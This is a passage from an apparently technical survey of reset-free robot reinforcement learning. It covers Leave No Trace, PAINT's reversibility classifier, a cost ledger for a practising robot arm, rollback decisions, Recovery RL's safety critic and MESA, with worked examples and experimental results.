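Leave No Trace reduces the number of mistakes that the robot cannot undo but does not rule them out, so it suits tasks where a person can undo them. A robot can lose a puck a few times and keep learning if a person puts it back, but a robot that destroys its own arm cannot use what it has learned.

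Eysenbach and colleagues also counted every manual reset the same. They point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, and suggest giving each kind of reset its own cost. According to *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), later researchers have mostly continued to minimise or budget interventions without accounting for the robot time, wear and human attention that each attempt uses.

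### PAINT: a classifier trained on human labels

Under Leave No Trace, the robot calls a person when it has failed to return to its start. But a robot that is just bad at resetting may still be able to keep learning from where it is. *When to Ask for Help*, by Annie Xie, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues, introduced PAINT, short for "proactive agent interventions". With PAINT, the robot instead calls for help based on an estimate of whether it is in an irreversible state.

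The estimate comes from a *classifier*, a small neural network trained on human labels to give each state a score between 0 (irreversible) and 1 (reversible). Labelling every state would take too long, but Xie and colleagues noticed that most labels follow from others. If the robot cannot recover from a state, it cannot recover from any later state until somebody resets it, so all the states before a reversible one must also be reversible.

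Suppose a robot has recorded 1,000 steps, and by the end the mug is out of reach. A person checks step 500 and sees the mug within reach, so the first 500 states are reversible. At step 750 the mug is out of reach, so every state from there on is irreversible. Each check halves the number of unlabelled states, so about ten checks label all 1,000. The person makes these checks when they come to reset the scene, so the labelling needs no extra visit.

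The labels also change the forward policy's value function. PAINT replaces the reward for entering an irreversible state with R_min − ε, where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε sets the size of the extra penalty. Since the robot would stay stuck and receive this reward at every later step, the total value is

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

The learner can use this value directly instead of learning it by being stuck for a long time. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is −10.

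For states not yet labelled, PAINT takes an average weighted by the classifier's score. If an action would be worth 50 in a reversible state and the score is 0.9, the action's value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−10) = 44. At a score of 0.2, the value is 2.

Xie and colleagues proved that if the classifier's error is at most δ in every state, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)². This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a negligible ε, the bound is 20,000δ. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is informative only if the classifier's error is below 0.005 in every state.

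When the score for the current state falls below 0.5, the robot stops following its policy. It takes random actions for a fixed period (300 steps in the two manipulation tasks) and then asks for a reset. The random actions give the classifier more examples of irreversible states, and in one test the robot learned less efficiently without them. On a real arm, though, 300 random movements next to a fallen object could cause damage.

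### How often PAINT asked for help

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks.

| Task | What the robot cannot undo | Resets | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Entering a trench | One every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping the mug outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

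One of the comparison methods in the maze was SQRL, which trains a safety critic on violations and needed labels for 200,000 states. In the running task, PAINT reached its final performance after about as many resets as a method that received a correct label at each of three million steps.

On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed roughly one reset per 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms. It was compared with Leave No Trace and with MEDAL, whose reset policy returns the robot to states from human demonstrations. MEDAL has no rule for asking for help, so it used only the 10 scheduled resets, and it made no meaningful progress.

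The comparison with Leave No Trace is somewhat uneven. In Xie and colleagues' version, the agent called for help after a single failed reset attempt of 300 steps, although Eysenbach and colleagues had found that allowing four attempts could cut manual resets by more than half. Leave No Trace also uses no human labels.

PAINT has the same circularity as Leave No Trace, because the robot has to enter irreversible states before a person can label them. In the mug task, however, the researchers gave PAINT 1,000 randomly generated examples of irreversible states before training. This is one way to avoid the problem, provided somebody can describe the dangerous states in advance.

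The classifier also makes mistakes. In the maze, it correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the robot could easily have left. Xie and colleagues consider this helpful because it keeps the robot close to the useful path, but it would hinder the robot if the goal moved. Marking an irreversible state as reversible is worse for a robot working alone, because the robot then stays stuck without asking for help. This may happen when a new kind of irreversible state first appears late in training.

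The labelling shortcut is also sensitive to human error, since one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half of the recording. When 20% of the answers about trench states wrongly called them reversible, the robot succeeded 60% of the time, and even that required a majority vote over ten neighbouring states. When the errors instead called reversible states near the trenches irreversible, it succeeded 80% of the time. Requesting labels only for states with scores close to 0.5 reduced the number PAINT needed in the maze to fewer than 100, and it succeeded about as often.

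In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot that explores by driving learns from records of past interactions to predict when an intervention, such as a corrected waypoint, is likely to be useful. The paper uses this criterion rather than whether the robot is stuck, because a person can't always help a stuck robot and can sometimes help one that isn't stuck.

### Reversibility from the order of events

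A robot can also learn about reversibility without human labels, from the order in which events happen. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed this in 2021. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) explain in *Learning to Undo* that the method estimates how often one state comes after another when both appear in the same stretch of experience. Suppose a robot has 100 recordings that each show a cup both whole and broken. If the whole cup comes first in all 100, that suggests breaking it is irreversible. If a mug is on the left before it is on the right in 52 of 100 recordings, the robot can probably move it both ways.

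The order of events depends on the robot's habits as well as on physics. If a robot always carries mugs from the table to the shelf, the mugs are always on the table first, even though the robot could carry them back. Sorstkins and colleagues identify this weakness and add that a short time window excludes any return that takes longer.

Xie and colleagues gave this method a rule for requesting resets and compared it with PAINT, using pairs of states at most ten steps apart. The method needed significantly more resets than PAINT on the mug and peg tasks and made slower progress per reset on the running task. Human labels therefore reduced the need for resets in these tests, but people had to give a thousand or more answers per task.

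### Asking for a reset when little changes

Zhang and Weihs (2023) argue in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* that human labels miss many of the states that stall learning. For example, an apple that has rolled behind a bowl is still within reach in principle, but a robot early in training may never manage to grasp it. Zhang and Weihs call such states *near-irreversible*. Which states are near-irreversible depends on the robot's current skill, so a fixed set of labels goes out of date as the robot learns.

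Their robot instead divides its recent experience into blocks and measures how much the states vary within each one, for example by their standard deviation. When enough blocks fall below a set threshold, it requests a reset. Zhang and Weihs also replaced the forward and reset policies with a single policy that receives a new random goal at intervals, without a reset between goals.

The tests covered simulated pick-and-place, peg insertion and a search for household objects. After 100 million steps of the search task, the robot had used 635 resets and found its target in 55.1% of trials in unfamiliar homes. Standard training reached 50.4% with about two million resets. The new method learned more slowly at first. At the halfway point, its success rate was 21.6%, compared with 43.1% for standard training.

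The search task has no irreversible states, because the robot only drives around an otherwise static home. Yet a version with no resets after the initial set-up reached only 33.9%. Resets must therefore have helped in some way other than rescuing the robot from such states, perhaps by giving it more varied experience.

A lack of variety is a sign that learning has stalled, not that the robot has caused damage. A robot that breaks a glass and carries on with the other dishes will still see plenty of variety. The test could also miss a trap like the trenches in PAINT's maze, where a stuck robot can move about freely. Because the test uses past behaviour, it shortens the time a robot spends stuck but does not stop it from getting stuck.

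RSA, the algorithm in Lee's (2025) *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, also uses behaviour to avoid task-specific rules. It detects irreversible states from an encoding of what the robot does in them, not from the states themselves. It also picks practice states that are neither too easy nor too hard for the robot at its current stage. Lee reports that RSA performed better than earlier algorithms with fewer manual resets, in both reversible and irreversible environments.

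### When the simulator does the undoing

Sorstkins and colleagues combined an estimate of reversibility with an undo operation called *rollback*. For each action, their program keeps a running estimate of how often the agent gets back to its earlier state within K steps, and it penalises actions with low estimates. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program returns the agent to the state it has just left.

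They tested this on two small grid tasks. In one, the agent walks along a cliff edge, and it loses 100 points for a fall and returns to the start. The full method reduced falls from 2.2 per episode with ordinary learning to 0.004. Rollback alone did equally well, but the reversibility penalty alone led to slightly more falls than ordinary learning, 2.4 per episode. The results followed the same pattern in the other task, in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger.

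So the benefit came from returning to an earlier state at will, which only a simulator can do. A robot that falls has to climb back or call for help, and Leave No Trace's reset policy was supposed to solve the problem of learning to climb back.

Learned reset policies also have drawbacks. *CRONOS* tested several methods on simulated pick-and-place tasks with a limit of 1,000 resets. The reset policies were as slow to learn as the original task, and the arm could still get stuck while practising them. As the number of resets grew, only the methods that reset every unrecoverable scene continued to improve.

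Some recent systems for real robots do not learn the reset. In *ReBound* (2026), a fixed controller takes over after a collision and uses a model of the vehicle to compare many possible manoeuvres. The learned driving policy resumes only after the vehicle has gone a set number of steps without another collision. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent restores the scene using programmed robot skills. For delicate jobs, the agent returns the robot to the start of the hardest part, such as just before it inserts a pin. Both approaches need engineers who know in advance how to undo the likely mishaps.

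### Tests under changed conditions

Eysenbach and colleagues trained and tested each robot in the same simulated setting, and Sorstkins and colleagues did the same with their grids. Xie and colleagues added random noise to the robot's movements in the maze. PAINT kept working until the noise was about as large as the movements, but this experiment tested noisy dynamics rather than a change after training.

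Zhang and Weihs tested the trained pick-and-place robot under changed conditions. It did about as well as in training when objects and goals were in new positions, but worse with new lighting and materials. With unfamiliar objects, its success rate was about 10% or lower. These tests measured how well the finished policy did its task, not whether the robot could still tell when it needed a reset.

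The methods would probably differ on that point. Suppose the rubber on a gripper wears smooth, and the arm can no longer pick up a mug from a corner of the table where it always could before. Leave No Trace's Q-functions would still give the corner a high score, so the robot would not abort early, but it would call for help after the reset policy failed N times. PAINT's classifier judges the mug's position, and people have always labelled that position reversible, so the robot might keep trying until the next scheduled reset. PAINT had no scheduled resets in the running task.

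## What a trial and a reset cost: a robot arm that practises unattended

Leave No Trace and PAINT reduce how often a robot has to call a person. But a robot that never calls anyone can still spend hours on failed attempts and wear out its motors. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Vedant Telrandhe and Sushil Sharma recorded the resources a real arm used on every attempt while practising unattended.

### Two policies that reset each other

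Telrandhe and Sharma printed and assembled the arm, an SO-101, which is an open-source design with six small servo motors. It has two tasks. In *place*, the arm moves a cube from a taped square on the table into a tray, and in *retrieve*, it moves the cube back. Each success leaves the cube where the other task begins, so the arm can alternate between them without a person's help.

Telrandhe and Sharma used human demonstrations to train a separate policy for each task. The policies did not change during practice, so the experiment measured the cost of practice but not what a robot might learn from it.

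A camera program locates the cube, and a *scheduler* chooses the next action. If the cube is on the square, the arm tries to place it. If it is in the tray, the arm tries to retrieve it. If it is anywhere else, the scheduler calls a person. Each attempt lasts at most about 48 seconds, and the arm then takes 5 seconds to return to a fixed home pose.

The return to the home pose was a late addition. The *place* policy worked alone but failed all five times inside the loop. Every demonstration had started from the home pose, whereas each attempt in the loop started wherever the last one had ended. Returning the arm to the home pose solved the problem, much as it had helped in Wu and colleagues' simulations.

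### A ledger and an objective

For each attempt n, the arm's *ledger* records three costs:

c_n = (t_n, d_n, h_n)

Here t_n is the time in seconds, d_n is the total angle through which the joints moved, and h_n is the number of human interventions. Joint travel is a proxy for motor wear, although Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet checked it against the motors' current or temperature.

They propose a *cost-aware* scheduler, which chooses attempts to maximise

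J = E[ Σ (G_n − λ_t t_n − λ_d d_n − λ_h h_n) ]

G_n is the *competence gain*, or how much attempt n improves the robot's skill. The weights λ express how much the operator minds using a second of robot time, a degree of joint travel or a moment of attention. With all three weights at zero, the scheduler pursues learning regardless of how much time, joint travel or attention it uses.

If the policies do not change, there is no competence gain, so G_n is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose each second of robot time costs 0.01 and the other weights are zero. A 48-second attempt then costs 0.48, so it is worth making only if its chance of success is above 48%. For a 20-second attempt, the threshold is 20%.

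The ledger does not record permanent damage separately. If the gripper broke, h_n would rise by one, just as it does when a person nudges the cube back into reach.

### What failures cost

In a ten-minute pilot session, the arm made 11 attempts, succeeded in six and needed human help once. Failures made up 45% of the attempts but 56% of the execution time (242 of 434 seconds). A failed attempt took about 48 seconds on average, compared with 32 for a successful one.

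At the end of the pilot, *retrieve* failed twice in a row, with the gripper hovering a centimetre or two above the cube. The scheduler could only retry, and would have kept retrying, with each attempt taking 48 seconds.

An obvious remedy, similar to the one in Leave No Trace, is to call a person after a set number of consecutive failures. Telrandhe and Sharma compared a *retry limit* of two failures with the original *feasibility rule*, which calls a person only when the cube is out of place. They ran three sessions with the feasibility rule and two with the retry limit, totalling 51 minutes of robot time. The session clock stopped whenever a person was helping.

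| Measure | Feasibility rule | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Execution time spent on failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success, including returns to the home pose | 50 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690 degrees | 8,326 degrees |
| Interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

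The retry limit did worse on every measure, but the experiment was too small to show that the rule was responsible. If both rules had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large (79% versus 66%) would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). For the share of time lost to failures, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance two times in five (p = 0.40).

All three sessions with the feasibility rule had higher success rates than both sessions with the retry limit. But there are only ten ways to divide five sessions into groups of three and two, so chance alone would produce this ordering one time in ten, which is the lowest probability this test can give with five sessions.

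There is also little reason to expect the retry limit to lower the success rate. The arm used the same two policies under both rules, and the limit took effect only after two attempts in a row had failed.

The gap in human time comes largely from a single 130-second intervention. Spread over 21 successes, it accounts for about 6 of the 10.4 seconds per success under the retry limit. Dealing with cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule, took 7.1 of the 10.4 seconds. Setting up the sessions took 2.5, and responding to calls triggered by the retry limit took only 0.8.

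### Why calling for help did not pay

A retry limit is useful if failures come in streaks, because two failures in a row then suggest that a third attempt will fail. Telrandhe and Sharma found no sign of such streaks. *Place* attempts made straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 28 out of 47 (60%) for all *place* attempts. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate tendency for failures to cluster.

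Under the feasibility rule, the arm never failed more than twice in a row, so there were no long runs of failures for a limit to cut short. Of the 19 failed *place* attempts, 11 ended sooner than a typical success, usually because the gripper dropped the cube beside the tray.

The pilot had ended with the kind of repeated failure that a retry limit is meant for. Before the comparison, Telrandhe and Sharma retrained *retrieve* with 25 more demonstrations, which started from failure states. It then succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts, up from three of six in the pilot. The extra training may have removed the repeated failures that made the limit seem necessary.

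Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet run the cost-aware scheduler on the arm. They replayed a simple version of its rule on the logs, using only the attempts made before each decision. The rule estimates the chance of success straight after a failure, p_now, and the chance from a fresh start, p_fresh. It calls a person only if

(p_fresh − p_now) × 50 seconds > λ_h × 8.8 seconds

A success normally takes 50 seconds of robot time, and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds. If a second of human time counts the same as a second of robot time (λ_h = 1), a reset has to raise the chance of success by just over 17 percentage points to be worth requesting. The estimated benefit was negative at all ten decision points, so the rule never triggered a request for help at any weight on human time from 0.05 to 4.

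This was the sensible choice on these logs, but a scheduler that could never call for help after a failure would have made it too. Showing that prices are useful would require scenes in which some starting states are much worse than others. The planned experiment gives the scheduler a third option, nudging the cube into a better position, and runs each of four schedulers for 20 sessions. Telrandhe and Sharma consider the comparison with the retry limit the most important, because pricing adds nothing if a simple limit does equally well.

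### Reversibility within a budget

The ledger records what it cost to undo an action, but planning requires knowing beforehand how much it might cost. Canonaco and colleagues define an action as *k-bounded* reversible if the agent can undo every possible outcome at a cost of at most k.

Weak and strong reversibility each have their own budget. Each outcome has a lowest-cost successful way back, and the weak budget is the highest of these costs. The strong budget is the highest cost the agent could incur on the way back, which has no limit if the way back contains a loop, as it did for the shopping program's order.

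The arm undoes *place* with *retrieve*. If each attempt at *retrieve* takes 25 seconds, the weak budget for undoing a successful placement is 25 seconds. There is no finite strong budget, because the arm could fail any number of times. If each failure leaves the cube where it was, the observed success rate of 30 in 32 means the undo would take about 27 seconds on average.

Canonaco and colleagues do not use averages because their planning models contain no probabilities. An undo that works 94% of the time and one that works 5% of the time can therefore have the same weak budget and no strong budget. This is a serious limitation in robotics, where almost any movement can fail.

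A retry limit can put an upper bound on how long an undo takes. If the arm makes at most two attempts of 48 seconds and a person then needs 8.8 seconds to move the cube, the undo takes at most about 105 seconds, plus the return to the home pose and any wait for the person. A limit that saves nothing on average may therefore still be worthwhile for an operator who needs a guaranteed maximum. The guarantee holds only if the person can always put things right, so it does not cover a broken cube.

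Canonaco and colleagues suggest treating an action with a small strong budget as low-risk. The agent may need a person's approval before taking an action that is irreversible or has no acceptable strong budget. The arm's scheduler calls a person only after an action, which is too late to prevent the harm from an irreversible one.

### Checking before undoing

Sometimes a robot suspects a mistake but does not know whether there is anything to undo. *AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated robot that pours liquid into cups. Suppose the robot has measured the cups, decided that cup 3 is the least full and started pouring. It then receives a warning that somebody may have swapped the cups. The robot can carry on, undo its work (a *rollback*), or measure again.

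Let q be the probability that the robot's belief is wrong, B the cost of a rollback and r the cost of a check. An immediate rollback costs B. If the robot checks first, it always pays r but pays B only if the belief turns out to be wrong, so the expected cost is r + qB. Checking is therefore cheaper than an immediate rollback when

r < (1 − q)B

The right-hand side is the rollback cost multiplied by the chance that no rollback is needed. If a rollback takes 60 seconds and the belief has a 30% chance of being wrong, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than 42 seconds. A 10-second check cuts the expected time from 60 seconds to 28. If the belief has a 90% chance of being wrong, the limit falls to 6 seconds. The 10-second check would then raise the expected time to 64 seconds, so the robot should start the rollback without checking.

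Carrying on is best when the warning is probably false. Suppose an uncorrected mistake is as bad as losing 100 seconds of work. If there is a 5% chance that the belief is wrong, carrying on loses 5 seconds on average, while checking first loses 13. At 30%, carrying on loses 30 seconds and checking loses 28, so checking is slightly better.

The rule does not work for irreversible actions. A robot that has poured syrup into water cannot separate them again, so Liu and colleagues set B to infinity. As long as q is below 1, the inequality then holds for every check with a finite cost, however unlikely the belief is to be right. But r + qB is also infinite, so the comparison is between two infinite costs.

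A check after an irreversible action can still reveal a false alarm, but if the alarm was real, the robot has to pass the problem on, for example to a person. Checking before the action is more useful because the robot can still cancel it and may lose nothing by doing so. If there is a 5% chance of pouring into the wrong glass and the loss is equivalent to 1,000 seconds of work, the expected loss is 50 seconds, which justifies a 10-second check. This calculation requires someone to assign the loss a finite value.

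Liu and colleagues proved their rule under three assumptions. Errors in beliefs must occur independently and affect separate actions, rollback costs must add up without overlapping, and a check must establish whether a belief is true without disturbing anything. Their pouring task breaks the first assumption, since swapping two cups makes beliefs about both wrong at once. For that task, AquaMend therefore uses a more general method that compares the expected benefit of one more check with the best decision available now.

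In 32 simulated scenarios, this method recovered 28 times, compared with 24 for restarting the whole task, and its average loss was 21.6% lower. Decision-theoretic troubleshooting, an approach from the 1990s that also weighs observations against repairs, recovered 25 times with almost the same average loss (72.1 against 71.4). Only the advantage over restarting was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues have not tested AquaMend on a physical robot.

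### Making physical practice cheaper

Telrandhe and Sharma took the idea of paired tasks from *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which used it for reinforcement learning on a much more complicated robot. This robot has a four-fingered hand with 16 joints, mounted on an arm with six more. It had to turn a three-pronged object to a chosen angle in its palm, and a robot still learning to do this drops the object constantly.

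Gupta and colleagues treated recovery from a drop as further tasks for the robot to learn. The robot learned to push the object to the centre of the table, pick it up, flip it into the palm and turn it there. A person wrote a *task graph* that determined which task the robot practised in each situation. If the robot dropped the object, it went back to practising the push to the centre. Early in training it mostly practised this push, and it practised the later tasks more as the earlier ones became reliable.

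After training for about 60 hours without human intervention, the robot succeeded at turning the object 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it learned to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall and succeeded more than 60% of the time after about 25 hours. On simulated tasks, a method that learned a single reset policy, as Leave No Trace does, never reached the later stages of the task graph.

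Training needed no human interventions, but that count doesn't include the 60 hours of robot time or the wear on 22 joints. Gupta and colleagues built a hand that could do contact-heavy work for more than 100 hours without breaking, while most earlier robot hands were much more fragile. Their method also assumes that succeeding at one task always leaves the robot in a state from which it can start the next.

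In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to choose what the robot practises instead of following a fixed order. They argue that a robot able to tidy up any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to be learning, so their system, FIND, leaves the scene as it is. The model identifies which of eight tasks, such as opening a drawer or hanging up a mug, are possible with the table in its current state. It also compares images from before and after each attempt to judge whether it succeeded.

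FIND chooses among the possible tasks at random but favours those the robot is bad at. A task's weight is its failure rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that no task disappears from practice. If the robot can either close the drawer (90% success) or stack two cubes (40% success), the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises stacking six times out of seven.

FIND explores cautiously. It starts from π0.5, the pre-trained model that Huang and colleagues also used, and learns only small corrections to that model's movements. The arm makes a corrected movement only if a learned value function rates it sufficiently higher than the original.

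Over five runs, the average success rate on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to intervene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. Of these interventions, 21 were needed because an object had landed in an awkward position, seven because objects had become hard to separate, and two because an object had left the robot's reach. Fang and colleagues attribute most of these cases to positions that the training data barely covered.

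FIND gives weak tasks more weight regardless of how much time or help a failure requires. A task that the robot nearly always fails gets a high weight even if each failure takes a minute and ends in a call for help. A scheduler that accounted for time and help would also prioritise weak tasks, but only while the robot's success rate was improving enough to justify them.

Both systems avoid irreversible actions through the choice of tasks. FIND's eight tasks form four pairs in which each task undoes the other, and Gupta and colleagues' graph provides a way back from each expected failure. Neither approach offers a way to practise a task that can't be undone, such as cracking an egg.

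### The case for practising in simulation

A robot can also practise in a simulator, where resets take almost no time or labour. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, take advantage of this with a method called OmniReset. The simulator starts the robot in many different states rather than always the same one: reaching for the object, touching it, holding it in the air, or with the object almost in place. The robot first learns to finish the task from close to the goal and then from further and further away, without human demonstrations.

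The researchers then trained a camera-based policy on 80,000 simulated runs with varied lighting and physical properties, and tested it on a real arm without further training.

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 44% | 56% |
| Inserting a drawer | 84% | 15% |

The peg result strongly supports using simulation, since a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded only about 2% of the time. But simulated results were poor predictors of which tasks would work in reality, and the task that did best in simulation did worst on the real robot.

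The robot also relied heavily on retrying. It inserted the peg on the first try in only 22% of trials, and most of its successes came after it had dropped the peg or lost its grip. A failed try with a peg wastes a few seconds. If the object were glass, a drop could break it, so the first-try rate would be the relevant figure.

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder thinks having people correct a robot's mistakes on every new task is untenable, and has "a high degree of confidence" in a route from the real world into a conventional simulator and back.

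Simulation already works well for some skills. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without adjustments. Lee adds that this strategy works less well for many other tasks. Simulators also take work to build, and AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) warned that the effort could become prohibitive if every new task and setting needed its own simulator.

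The main reply is that a robot still has to improve after it leaves the simulator. *From generalists to specialists*, a USC blog post, argues that human demonstrations and resets cannot keep up with the variety of real places, so robots must adapt to them on their own. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery and resource costs among the factors that determine whether a deployed robot's gains accumulate. Telrandhe and Sharma see their work as complementing OmniReset, because every reset is physical once a robot is in use.

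The two positions are compatible. A robot can make its most destructive mistakes in simulation and keep physical trials for what the simulator gets wrong. Even small differences between simulation and reality can cause failures. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) raised a table by 6 millimetres. A simulation-trained arm with a rigid gripper then lifted the object in only 36.7% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper, the same table height and no change to what the robot had learned, the arm lifted the object in 63.3% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%.

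## Handing control to a recovery policy: Recovery RL and SEVI

A robot that practises outside a simulator needs a way to interrupt a trial before it does damage. Leave No Trace interrupts a trial when the robot seems unlikely to get back to its starting state, but safety does not always require being able to return there. An arm that is about to tip over a milk carton only needs to move a few centimetres away, and can then continue the trial.

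*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot two policies. The *task policy* learns to earn reward, and the *recovery policy* takes over when a safety violation seems likely and steers the robot to a safer state nearby.

### Staged failures

Leave No Trace and PAINT learn what to avoid mainly from mistakes made during training. Recovery RL starts with *offline data*, recorded before training and including deliberate violations. In an early draft, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggested that a person could gently tip over a glass so that the robot need not learn the same lesson by knocking it off the table. The recording does not have to show the robot succeeding at its task.

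Simple programs produced the recordings for the experiments. In the navigation tasks, the program put the robot in a random place and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In another simulated task, a gripper had to pull out a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The program guided the gripper towards the block and added random jitter when it got close. This recording had 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained a violation.

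Without this preparation, the robot did much worse on the block task. But a recording of 1,000 steps also worked well, and at the same rate it would contain only about 18 violations.

Deliberately causing failures to build a training set is practical when the violations are reversible or the objects are cheap, but few people would crash a quadrotor 18 times to do so.

### How a safety critic scores an action

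The recording trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation after a given action. The idea comes from *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which introduced SQRL, one of the methods that Xie and colleagues compared with PAINT. The critic's score for action a_t in state s_t is

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

Here c_t is 1 if the state violates a safety limit and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a discount factor. In a violating state, the score is 1 and the calculation stops, because a violation ends the episode. In any other state, the score is γ_risk times the expected score at the next step. People or sensors therefore have to label only the violations, and training assigns risk to the steps that led to them.

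Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the arm is certain to knock over a carton. An action one step before the violation scores 0.9, and the score falls to 0.81 at two steps before, 0.73 at three, 0.66 at four, and 0.59 at five. With a threshold of 0.65, the filter allows the action five steps before the violation and blocks the one four steps before. The recovery policy then has four actions to save the carton, or 0.4 seconds if the arm acts ten times a second.

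The score combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. With the same settings, an action with a 70% chance of a violation on the next step, and no risk after that, scores 0.63 and passes. The score equals the probability of a violation only when the discount is 1.

Raising the discount factor gives an earlier warning. At 0.99, a threshold of 0.65 blocks an action up to 42 steps before a violation that is certain to occur. But Thananjeyan (2022) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* that if the discount factor is too high, the critic gives high scores across so much of the map that it no longer separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

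On a physical robot, the researchers used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. These values allow an action with a 9% chance of a violation on the next step (0.55 × 0.09 = 0.0495). If a violation is certain, recovery starts five steps before it.

The score also depends on what the robot does after the action. Recovery RL trains its critic on the combined behaviour of the two policies, so the score includes the effect of the recovery policy taking over again if necessary. If the recovery policy improves, scores near a hazard fall, and the filter lets the task policy go closer.

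### Switching policies

At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it. If the score is at or below the threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses a different one. The recovery policy is trained only to minimize the critic's score.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The *model-free* kind is a network that outputs an action directly. The *model-based* kind uses a learned model of the dynamics to compare possible sequences of actions.

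Suppose the task policy proposes pushing forward and the recovery policy pulls the arm back instead. If the robot records only the pull, the task policy learns nothing about the push and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore stores the outcome under the action the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns that proposing a push in this position leads to the arm backing away. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded at the block task.

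### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes plus 1 by its violations plus 1. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best earlier method. Most of the earlier methods used the same critic and recording but trained a single policy to balance reward against risk.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cables make its movements somewhat imprecise. The robot had to use overhead camera images to bring the tip of its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was three times that of the next best method. The comparison included only two other methods, one of which ignored safety, and each method was run three times.

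The ratio doesn't show how many violations occurred. A robot with 199 successes and 19 violations scores 10, and so does one with 19 successes and one violation. On the simulated block task, at least, the robot had both more successes and fewer violations with model-based recovery than with any other method.

### Missed warnings and failed recoveries

A violation can happen because the critic gave no warning or because the recovery policy couldn't prevent it. Thananjeyan's thesis reports how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The ranges below cover the model-free and model-based versions.

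| Task | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|
| Pulling out a block | 95–98% |
| Maze, with the robot's position known | 83–86% |
| Maze, from camera images | 58–72% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
| Avoiding obstacles on the surgical robot | 0% |

On the first block task, the critic gave a warning before nearly every violation, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Some of these warnings may have come too late for any policy to help, and Thananjeyan counts those cases as recovery failures.

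Thananjeyan finds the high percentages encouraging because a robot with a good critic and a poor recovery policy could call a person for help. But the 0.4 seconds in the carton example would not give that person enough time to respond unless the robot could safely stop and wait.

On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control. A better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them, because the critic never triggered the switch to it in time.

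### Changed dynamics

A critic can also fail because the robot has changed since the recording. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that Recovery RL needs a recording from the environment where the robot will work, but a real robot's dynamics change as its batteries run low and its joints wear. These changes leave the same states dangerous but alter which actions lead to them.

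MESA trains a critic on recordings from several versions of a robot, each with different dynamics, so that the critic can adapt quickly to a new version. It then updates the critic with a smaller recording from that version. In one simulated test, a running robot lost power in a joint that had worked in all the training recordings. Across the simulated tasks, MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods.

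The smaller recording for the running robot still had 40,000 steps, about 2,400 of which were violations. MESA did nearly as well with 10,000 steps, which would include about 600 violations at the same rate, but it did worse with 5,000. A physical robot that lost power in a joint would have to fall over many times to produce such a recording, so, as with Leave No Trace and PAINT, it would still have to fail before it could learn what to avoid.

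MESA also assumes that someone knows the robot has changed and makes a new recording. In these tests, the robot's observations did not directly show the change, so an ordinary critic could keep giving the old scores.

### SEVI: a risk score and an uncertainty score

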